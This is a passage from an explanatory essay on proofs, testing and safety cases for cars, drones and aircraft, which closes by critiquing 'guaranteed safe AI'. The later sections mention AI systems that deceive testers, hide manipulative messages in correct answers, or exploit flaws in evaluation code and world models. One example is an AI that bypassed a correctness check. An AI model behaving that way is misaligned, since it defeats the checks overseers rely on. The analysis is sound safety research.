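By November, the closures were no longer unforeseen either. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, but that the pattern persisted. After a missing event is added to the list of known hazards, the system still has to recognise it reliably and respond correctly.

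A car can drive into a closure while every part of it works as designed. The older standard for electronic systems in cars, ISO 26262, covers faults, such as a broken chip or a software bug. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed in 2017 that a car without such faults can still make an unsafe decision, and that no standard covered this. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification has a gap or because a sensor or algorithm cannot handle some situation. The reflective walls that caused errors in the racing car's LiDAR readings are an example, because the sensor was not broken.

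ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers are supposed to redesign or restrict the system to address known hazardous situations, and to search for unknown ones by analysis, simulation and driving until the remaining risk is acceptable. A proof can help with the first task by showing, for example, that a new rule handles construction closures in every variation the model allows. But it can't show that no unknown hazards remain, so developers depend on the search and on reports from cars in service to find them.

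### Proving safety for a whole family of surroundings

A drone operator often knows roughly what a flight area contains but not where everything is. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, treat the map itself as unknown. Their drone, modelled at the University of Bremen and partner institutions, takes off, flies towards its destination and lands, on a three-dimensional grid. It climbs when an obstacle blocks its next step and moves sideways when a no-fly zone does. A query to the solver Z3 asks whether any permitted map leads to a flight that breaks the rules:

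∃θ ∃X: Run(X, θ) ∧ ¬Φ(X, θ)

Here θ is the map, X is the flight, and Φ is the requirement that the drone land at its destination without hitting anything, entering a no-fly zone or exhausting its battery. If Z3 finds a solution, it consists of a map and a flight on that map that violates Φ. If Z3 shows that no solution exists, the drone satisfies Φ on every map in the family, for flights up to a fixed number of steps.

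In the ranges that the researchers label "safe", an obstacle's corner can lie at 31 positions along each horizontal axis, and its length, width and height can each take three values. With one obstacle and one no-fly zone, a family contains about 224 million maps, and with two of each, about 5 × 10¹⁶. Z3 usually settled such queries within seconds. It found no failing map in the safe ranges, although a few queries ran out of time. In the "risky" ranges, every query reported for the three largest grids produced a failing map. In one of these maps, a no-fly zone lies across the start of the route, and the drone, following its simple rules, flies into it.

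These results are weaker evidence of the drone's skill than the number of maps suggests, because the researchers chose the safe ranges to keep obstacles away from the normal route. In the example they explain, the drone never goes beyond row 28 of the grid, and every obstacle and no-fly zone begins at row 38 or later. The proof therefore confirms that the drone avoids areas that are not on its route. The failing maps are more informative, because the operator can use them to find where the rules need improvement.

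The proofs cover at most four obstacles and four no-fly zones, all stationary and within stated ranges of size and position. A surveyor can easily check these bounds against the site before a flight. But the model doesn't represent speed, and it checks safety only at grid points, so a real drone might clip the corner of a building between two points. The proofs also don't cover another drone crossing the route.

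SANDO (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026), a drone planner from MIT, accounts for moving obstacles that the drone discovers as it flies. It divides the next few seconds into intervals and, for each one, enlarges every obstacle by the greatest distance it could have travelled by then. It adds margins for errors in the estimated position and for the size of the drone, then plans a path through the remaining space.

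In the tests with a real drone among moving obstacles, the speed limit was 0.6 m/s, the error margin 0.3 m and the drone's radius 0.45 m. If each piece lasts half a second, SANDO keeps the centre of the drone about 1.05 m away from an obstacle's present outline in the first piece and 2.25 m away in the fifth. The drone can therefore pass an obstacle now at a distance that would be unsafe two seconds later. Each piece is a curve that stays inside the shape spanned by its four control points. If those points lie in a convex region of free space, so does the whole curve, and the proof covers every moment between checks.

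The theorem has five assumptions:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| No obstacle exceeds the speed limit | A person walks at 1.4 m/s, more than twice the limit in the tests |
| Position estimates are accurate to within the margin | A noisy sensor gives a larger error |
| The drone does not underestimate an obstacle's size | It sees a long object only from the end |
| The drone flies exactly as planned | Wind pushes it off course (the error margin can absorb small deviations) |
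| Moving obstacles that the drone isn't tracking are in space it hasn't seen | An object is in view, but the drone still takes it for part of the scenery |

The first four assumptions concern quantities, so wider bounds can help. A limit of 1.5 m/s would cover the walking person, but it would also increase the distance in the fifth piece to 4.5 m and might leave no path through a crowded room. The last assumption concerns an event in which something in plain view starts to move before the drone has recognised it as a moving obstacle. No speed limit helps in that case, because the planner applies the limit only to obstacles it is tracking and to unseen space.

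This gap mattered a great deal in simulation. When Kondo and colleagues gave SANDO the true positions of all obstacles, it reached its goal without a collision in all ten runs at each of three difficulty levels. When it had to rely on a simulated camera, the best success rates at those levels were 80%, 60% and 40%, mainly because the drone detected moving obstacles too late. The camera simulations also set the error margin to zero, although the positions were now estimates. The camera's narrow view made the task harder than it would be with a LiDAR that covers all directions.

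The real drone safely completed all twelve flights among moving obstacles. Twelve flights without a failure show only that the probability of a collision on flights like these is below about 25%, at 95% confidence. In one flight, the drone began tracking an obstacle 1.2 seconds before their closest approach. For the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of its attempts to find a new path failed, compared with 6.6% during the rest of that flight. The headline of MIT's news story about the planner, Zewe's *Planning system ensures a robot’s flight path will remain collision-free* (2026), omits these conditions.

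The guarantee also lasts only until the end of the current plan, which always leaves the drone hovering. If the drone hasn't found a new plan by then, it stays there, and an obstacle can move into it. Kondo and colleagues discuss having the drone fly away from approaching obstacles instead. This can keep it safe indefinitely, but only in open space and only if it is faster than every obstacle. The pilot in the aircraft game similarly needed to be able to out-accelerate the intruder.

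## How much confidence does a conditional proof justify?

The drone planner's theorem has five assumptions, and nobody can be certain that all five will hold on the next flight. Let A be the event that every assumption holds and F a failure, such as a collision. Then

P(F) = P(F | A) P(A) + P(F | not A) P(not A)

Since no probability exceeds 1, this gives a simple bound:

P(F) ≤ P(F | A) + P(not A)

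A proof makes P(F | A) zero, provided that A includes the correctness of the proof checker, but the assumptions may still be false. Suppose engineers have proved that an autopilot never causes a catastrophic failure, and they are 99% sure that the model fits the aircraft. The upper bound on the probability of such a failure during a one-hour flight is then 1%, which is ten million times aviation's usual target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

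Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain where this target comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems that can each fail catastrophically in ten ways, and each kind of failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet will have on average about one catastrophe in its lifetime.

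The 1% bound is pessimistic, because an aircraft may fly safely even when its model is wrong. If a wrong model leads to disaster only once in 10,000 flight hours, the risk is 1% of 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is still a thousand times the target. To meet the target despite a 1% doubt, the engineers would need evidence that a wrong model leads to disaster at most once in 10⁷ hours, which the proof does not provide.

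Doubts about separate assumptions can also add up. If a proof depends on ten assumptions, each 99.9% certain, the chance that at least one fails may be as high as 1%. The total has to include assumptions nobody wrote down, like the level road in the braking example, and there is no good way to measure the probability of having forgotten one.

### What testing can show

Engineers could try to reach the target by testing the finished machine, which requires no model. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long this would take for a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails, so testing one unit would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years, and these systems are so expensive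 that engineers can rarely test more than ten.

Extrapolating from bugs that programmers have already fixed doesn't help much. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over six successive versions. Butler and Finelli assumed that this trend would continue. At ten inputs per second, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

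Redundancy seems more promising, but its benefit depends on how independently the redundant parts fail. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, the computer takes a majority vote, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

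A weaker dependence could go unnoticed. Suppose each version fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and two fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, more than 300 times too low.

Cars have an easier target, because human drivers are much less reliable than aircraft. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the American rates for 2013, which were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95% confidence:

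| Claim | Distance for deaths | Distance for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if none occur during the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The measured rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

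A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release.

### What a large fleet has shown

Waymo's robotaxis have since driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of their injury crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo compared 271.3 million driverless miles, driven through June 2026, with human driving in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, versus 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

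The human figures come from police records, weighted by where in each city the robotaxis drive. Waymo raised the human rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, the human figures exclude freeways, and the cities get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

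The evidence about deaths is weaker. The fleet's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only if nobody dies over that distance, and Waymo's published rates don't separate deaths from serious injuries.

These statistics measure safety on real streets directly, so they don't depend on a model of pedestrians or sensors. However, Waymo could collect them only by putting driverless cars on the road. The mileage is also far too small to demonstrate the level of safety aviation requires. At 25 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, the bound for trials without a failure would be about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 300 times the aviation target.

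### Adding experience to a proof

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it drives. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, a researcher who had revisited their question with colleagues recommends asking how much the driving adds to earlier confidence. The researcher also warns that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on what engineers could claim beforehand.

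A short calculation shows how much a proof could contribute. Let q be the probability, judged before operation, that an assumption is false. If so, suppose the system fails at an unknown constant rate λ. After T hours without a failure, the remaining risk per hour is approximately

q λ e^(−λT)

If λ were large, the system would probably have failed already, and if λ is very small, the false assumption does little harm. The risk is greatest at λ = 1/T, where it equals q/(eT), or about 0.37q/T.

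With 1% doubt, the engineers therefore need about 3.7 million failure-free hours to bring the risk down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The fleet of 100 aircraft would reach that total in 12 years. With 0.01% doubt, they need only 37,000 hours, which one machine could complete in a little over four years. Without any prior confidence, they would need about 3 billion hours of testing to show the same rate at 95% confidence.

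The result depends on q, which is a judgement. Like the bound for trials without a failure, it assumes that conditions stay the same.

### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby developed a more detailed method for systems with a backup. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail in up to one in 1,000 emergencies. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system a "possibly perfect" channel and describe it by the probability that it is imperfect rather than how often it fails.

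The distinction matters because engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two complex channels. An emergency that defeats one is likely to be a difficult one, so the other is also more likely to fail. Perfection, by contrast, doesn't vary from one emergency to the next. Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. If p_A is the probability that A fails in a random emergency and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, then

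P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

This bound pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The two probabilities can be multiplied because, once both are known, learning that B is flawed wouldn't change the probability that A will fail in this particular emergency.

In practice, assessors have only estimates of the two probabilities, and these may depend on each other. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, the assessors should also have less confidence in B. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes into a separate probability C:

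P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are now the assessors' estimates, assuming no common cause is present. Random testing under realistic conditions can support values of P_A down to about 10⁻⁴. The evidence for P_B includes proofs, reviews and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. Even a valid proof does not make P_B zero, because the specification may be wrong.

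With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better tests and proofs reduce both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the bound stays slightly above 10⁻⁵ because of C. As with the autopilot, the shared assumptions set the limit. British assessors commonly reject claimed failure probabilities below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system.

The same reasoning applies to a complex controller with a simple monitor. If the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, it can reduce the rate of undetected failures by a factor of up to 1,000, except for failures caused by parts the two share, such as sensors.

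On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The computer controlling the pumps computed the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate unit measured the fuel level, but the warning system used its readings only if both control computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a control computer was working properly, and this mistake disabled both the pumping and the warning.

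In 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903 received roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such rates implausible, so the monitor treated them as a sign of a faulty data connection, but the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The system reset the connection, and the displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had met its specification, so a proof of its correctness would have succeeded.

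### Bugs in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three formally verified systems for coordinating several computers. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, many of them serious. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results.

*Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017), a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes a paper that found bugs in these systems' specifications, auxiliary tools and shim layer (the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and network). The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although they looked for more than eight months.

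MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, gives examples of what correctness proofs relied on. The systems sent messages through an unverified operating system, and a specification could guarantee too little or too much, for instance about whether a request takes effect at most once. Both resemble a mismatch between a physical system and its model.

The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence for verification, because Fonseca and colleagues found such bugs in records of unverified systems. Jones (2017), replying to Faria on the mailing list, objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods at the same cost. The objection is reasonable, and the study doesn't answer it. Butler and Finelli had pointed out that researchers can make such comparisons by experiment only for systems of low or moderate reliability.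 The most reliable systems fail too rarely to show which method works better.

### The case for proofs

Proofs are most useful against rare combinations of events that the model includes. A test has to encounter such a combination to reveal a problem, and Butler and Finelli's figures show how long that can take. A proof covers a combination that occurs once in 10¹² runs as fully as a common one, so it can support a claim that a channel is perfect, while a finite number of tests can only support a claim that it rarely fails.

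An attempted proof can also reveal design errors before anyone is at risk, as with the dangerous advisories in the ACAS X table. How often this happens varies. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) notes that the developers of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar reported no errors in the original protocols. Those protocols were already well studied, so a new controller is probably more likely to contain errors that a proof would reveal.

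Writing the model also forces engineers to state conditions they might otherwise take for granted. A test driver can stop a car a hundred times without asking how strongly the brakes must work, but the proof for the braking car requires a value or a range for b.

None of this protects against a fault that the model leaves out, as when the verified racing cars crashed because of reflective walls. But with a proof, testers know where they no longer need to look. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all at the edges of the verified code, so testing specifications and interfaces is likely to find more errors than further testing of the protocols.

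### Recording the assumptions

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. As Littlewood and Rushby describe it, engineers first list the losses to avoid and how often each may occur. They then divide these claims into smaller ones, by hazard or by component, until they can support each with evidence. A proof is one piece of that evidence, and each of its assumptions becomes another claim that needs support.

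For the braking car with a minimum deceleration of 5 m/s², part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The modelled car never passes the obstacle | Machine-checked proof | The specification or the prover may contain an error |
| The real car brakes at 5 m/s² or more | Track tests with worn tyres on wet roads | Some roads may be more slippery than the test track |
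| The distance error is at most 2 m | Comparison with surveyed distances | The sensor may miss unusual surfaces |
| At most 0.1 s passes between decisions | Timing measurements under heavy load | A rare combination of tasks may take longer |
| The car stays on suitable roads | Map limits and a weather check | Conditions may change during a trip |

If a track test then measures only 4.5 m/s², the engineers know which part of the argument has failed and must redo the proof with the lower value. A reviewer can also challenge one row without understanding the proof. The case doesn't guarantee that the list is complete, and any probabilities in the last column are the assessors' beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

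Published proofs often give too little information for such a table. Li and colleagues urge researchers to explain how a guarantee depends on the starting state, describe and test limits on sensing and perception, state what they assume about neural networks, and report random uncertainty in a consistent form.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a software version is ready for the road, then uses crash statistics to check whether that process works. The statistics can show that a judgement was too optimistic, but only after the cars have been driving among people.

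## Can proofs relative to a world model make advanced AI safe?

A safety case for a robotaxi covers a machine that does one job on mapped streets. An advanced AI system may write software, plan experiments and advise governments, so its developers can't list in advance everything it might do. They mostly rely on having testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, then correcting what the testers find. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that this is inadequate for the most capable systems. OpenAI had ChatGPT tested for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also behave well only when it recognises a test. The paper therefore proposes that developers of the most capable systems provide quantitative guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

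### World model, specification and verifier

The approach that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier determines how well the AI system meets the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that others can check. If the verifier checks every output before it takes effect, the AI system that proposed the output can remain a black box.

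In the formal definition, the system follows a policy π, which chooses actions on the basis of past observations. For each state and action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so it can represent both chance and ignorance of the odds. The specification assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each policy and model, and the verifier V computes or estimates this number. The system has its guarantee if

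V(π, m) ⊆ the permitted values

For a car, ψ might be the highest collision probability per trip that the model allows, and the permitted values might run from zero to one in a million.

A separate requirement, not this condition, relates the world model to the real road: the model must cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the condition is the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the requirement is part of the assumption A.

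Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
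| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a sound bound on the failure probability, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, which at least calculates how much of the possible behaviour it has not yet covered. Developers can mix levels within one system, for example by modelling sensors rigorously and people loosely. The learned world models behind the robot safety filters would be at level 1, the level for trained black-box simulators.

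Specifications become harder to write as tasks become more open. Under a definition the paper offers, an event harms someone if it leads to an outcome worse than a default level and an alternative event would have led to a better one. To apply this definition to a chatbot's advice, the verifier would need to know what each reader will do with the advice. Developers can substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimises the substitute may satisfy it without avoiding harm. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety share this difficulty, because they also need some formal statement of what the system should do.

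### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had made stronger claims a year earlier. They call proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Their argument has three steps:

1. However intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.
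2. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is cheap. People can therefore demand proofs from an AI system they don't trust.
3. If powerful hardware refuses to run any program without a valid proof of compliance, no AI system or malicious user can make it break the rules.

They would apply the rule to computer chips, DNA synthesis machines, drones and the factories that make them. A terrorist group planning to release an engineered virus would then fail at every stage, because the design software, the synthesiser and the drones would not operate without a proof of safety. They expect the deployed programs to be mostly conventional code, which AI would write or extract from neural networks, because the networks are too messy to verify.

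The second step is sound, which is why a prover such as KeYmaera X can rely on a small trusted core. The first step is true only of the system that the theorem describes. A proof that a lock opens only with the right key does not cover an intruder who takes the door off its hinges. In Rowhammer, a real attack on computer memory, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells, although the program never writes to them. This is impossible in a model where memory changes only when a program writes to it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware. They propose using physics-based proofs that build up from simple components, and adding sensors that erase secret keys when someone tampers with the device. This would exclude many attacks, but each new proof would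 again depend on a model of the component.

Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that if no proof of safety exists, a hostile and very capable AI will probably find a way in. This claim that proof is necessary is easier to defend than the claim that proof is sufficient. A capable attacker looks for the rare flaws that ordinary users would hardly ever trigger.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs concern symbols, whereas the threats are in the physical world. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified properties of its software, but nobody proved that it would land. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Dalrymple paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. For instance, a model that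 only puts a temperature below 50 degrees may be right even though it cannot predict the temperature. This is sound overapproximation, which worked for the braking car with its range of decelerations.

Dickson's objection is correct, but it applies to every proof about a machine and does not make such proofs useless. For advanced AI, the difficulty is finding a model that allows for enough possibilities to include what really happens, but few enough that useful actions can still be proved safe. Ammann's example of a successful abstraction is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, whose designers modeled the soft rubber of the bat as three extra springs. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, though none against advanced players. But as Ammann notes, nobody has certified a bound on the error in the spring approximation.

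Dickson's second objection is that the worst threats are too complex to model, and that predicting how a new virus would affect people might take a simulation of an entire human body. Ammann replies that a much smaller model could suffice. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but cautious checks normally reject some useful things. However, the check may not be sound. Influenza viruses, for instance, attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that included only proteins could miss how they get in.

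Omohundro, commenting under Ammann's post, suggests instead that a biosafety board approve a list of safe DNA sequences, and that the proof show only that a synthesis machine cannot make anything else. This is far more feasible, because the model has to describe the machine and its possible attackers but not human biology. It also guarantees less than the 2023 paper's proposal, in which design software refuses anything not "provably safe for humans". The board has to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof cannot correct the board's mistakes.

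People are the hardest part of the surroundings to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a range of possible behaviour for each person without assigning probabilities. But if a traffic model lets people appear anywhere at any moment, only a parked car can be proved safe. Likewise, no chatbot message can be proved safe if the model lets readers do anything after any message. Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well.

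A very capable AI could also hide a manipulative message or a harmful feature inside a correct answer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for a calculation with a single result, but a bridge can have thousands of acceptable designs. For such cases, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice of solution can carry, which is less rigorous.

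Dickson's third objection, that nobody can measure the initial conditions completely, is the weakest. As with reachable sets, a proof can start from a range of states, and the measurement only has to show that the real state lies within that range. The objection still has some force in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even someone with perfect knowledge of physical laws could not tell whether a molecule is toxic without also knowing facts about human cells.

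In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues more generally that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world, and that the time would be better spent analysing specific threats directly. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing tool and turned down an offer to co-author the Dalrymple paper. Hatfield-Dodds also points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Ammann largely agrees on this point, but replies that the proofs would concern an output and its effects in the world model, not the AI's internal workings.

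Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the main criticism by saying that every safety method assumes something about the world, and that theirs makes the assumptions explicit. The reply is fair, but some assumptions are easier to check than others. Road statistics need no model of pedestrians, although they assume that future traffic will resemble past traffic. An explicit model helps if experts can measure what it assumes, as they can with a brake. But if the model describes how a society will react to a new technology, the proof adds little to the experts' own judgement.

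Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to seize power would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a verifier must be right about every plan it approves, while an attacker needs to be right about only one, and can choose a plan whose effects are easy to predict and change it when something unexpected happens.

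Short horizons and monitors reduce the demands on the model. Suppose the chance that the world model is wrong in any one step is at most ε. According to a footnote in the Dalrymple paper, a policy proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, this is 99% for 100 steps but 37% for 10,000. Ammann therefore suggests verifying short stretches and handing over to a backup controller when the next stretch can't be verified, as in the black-box Simplex architecture. This suits a power grid with a conventional controller ready to take over, but not actions with delayed and irreversible effects, such as publishing a virus sequence, which no backup controller can undo.

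In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Monitoring is useful because the guarantee depends on assumptions that may fail, so the comment is a stronger objection to the name "guaranteed safe" than to the method. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite general AI to argue that it is urgent. Ammann's reply does not refute this criticism, because it defends guarantees for particular applications and leaves open how much of the danger they would cover.

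### Is known physics enough?

At level 4, the most ambitious practical option, a proof connects the world model to the basic laws of physics. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warned that a proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories appear completely accurate in certain domains. Physicists don't yet have a settled theory of quantum gravity, for example, but its effects seem irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification can also require the system to stay within the conditions where these theories hold.

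This is a good answer for ordinary machines, since a future theory of quantum gravity is very unlikely to change the stopping distance of a car. But engineers calculate stopping distances from measured friction coefficients, not from particle physics. They use other approximations for fluids, semiconductors and metals, often chosen because they have worked in experiments. Even if the basic laws are complete, a level 4 model requires a proof that each approximation is sound in the conditions where engineers use it.

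Such a proof needn't simulate every atom. The total energy of a frictionless pendulum stays constant, which limits how high it can swing, and a barrier certificate works in a similar way. Engineers can design devices so that simple laws of this kind apply to them. Nobody has found comparable laws for a human brain or an economy, and Dalrymple and colleagues name the immense amount of computation required as a main obstacle to deriving world models from physics. The objection about future revisions therefore fails, but connecting the known laws to large, complicated systems remains difficult.

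### Searching for plans that pass

So far, the chance that a model is wrong has not depended on who chooses the plan, but it does with a strong optimiser, which is a system that searches through many plans for the best one.

Suppose a planner can choose among 1,000 wet roads, each of which allows 5 m/s² of braking. The car's sensor has a range of 60 m, so the car can drive safely at 24 m/s. The map wrongly lists one road as dry, with 8 m/s² of braking, so the verifier allows 31 m/s there. A planner that picks the fastest approved road will choose this one every time, whereas a driver picking at random would have a 0.1% chance of choosing it. If an obstacle then appears at the limit of the sensor's range, the car hits it at 19 m/s.

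More generally, let p be the probability that a randomly generated plan is dangerous but passes the check because the model is wrong. If the system tries n independent plans, the probability that at least one dangerous plan passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p equal to one in a million:

| Plans tried | Chance that a dangerous plan passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
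| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The system might still choose a safe plan instead, but this becomes less likely as the task gets harder. If only one plan in a billion does the job safely, then for every such plan, about 1,000 dangerous ones pass. The formula also assumes blind search. Similar plans tend to pass or fail together, which makes search less effective than the table suggests. But a planner that uses the model's predictions to keep improving its score may find the model's errors after far fewer attempts.

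If the model is a true overapproximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, no dangerous plan can pass, so p is zero and the formula gives zero for every n. A set that contains 99.9% of recorded behaviour doesn't guarantee this. The recordings come from ordinary operation, and an optimiser may choose plans unlike any in the recordings.

Experiments have shown the effect for decades. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary search for an electronic oscillator that tested real circuits and kept the ones with the strongest suitable output. One successful circuit was a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. A model of the transistors alone would not have included those signals.

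In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a simulator that a neural network had learned from a video game. The agent had to dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. In the learned simulator, it found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, which did not work in the real game. The researchers then made the simulator's predictions more random, using a setting called temperature:

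| Temperature | Average survival in the learned simulator | Average survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 steps | 193 steps |
| 1.0 | 1,145 steps | 868 steps |
| 1.15 | 918 steps | 1,092 steps |
| 1.3 | 732 steps | 753 steps |

An agent that acted at random survived for about 210 steps in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the trained agent therefore did no better than chance there, despite scoring almost perfectly in the simulator. Extra randomness made the simulator's errors harder to exploit, much as a wider model does, but too much made the agent worse. Extra randomness also gave no guarantee, because random variation around a wrong prediction may not include what really happens.

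More recent systems behave similarly. The simulated car that Seo and colleagues studied in 2025 could have driven into a forbidden region because its world model predicted a jump to safety. In the same year, the company Sakana AI announced large speed gains from an AI system that searched for faster programs for graphics processors. The company later reported that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

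A formal proof covers every input, so it would prevent the last kind of failure if the specification required correct results. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple gives this as a reason why a proof checker is much harder for AI systems to cheat than a set of tests. For a physical task, however, even when the checker is reliable, an optimiser can still find errors in the specification and the world model.

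### A Bayesian bound on harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues propose a guardrail that allows for uncertainty about the world model. It assigns each of many theories of the world a posterior probability w, which is how plausible the theory is given the data so far. Each theory also predicts a probability h that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product w × h, which is both plausible and pessimistic.

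Suppose a car proposes to drive at 20 m/s, and the guardrail considers three theories about the road:

| Theory | Posterior probability w | Probability of harm h | w × h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
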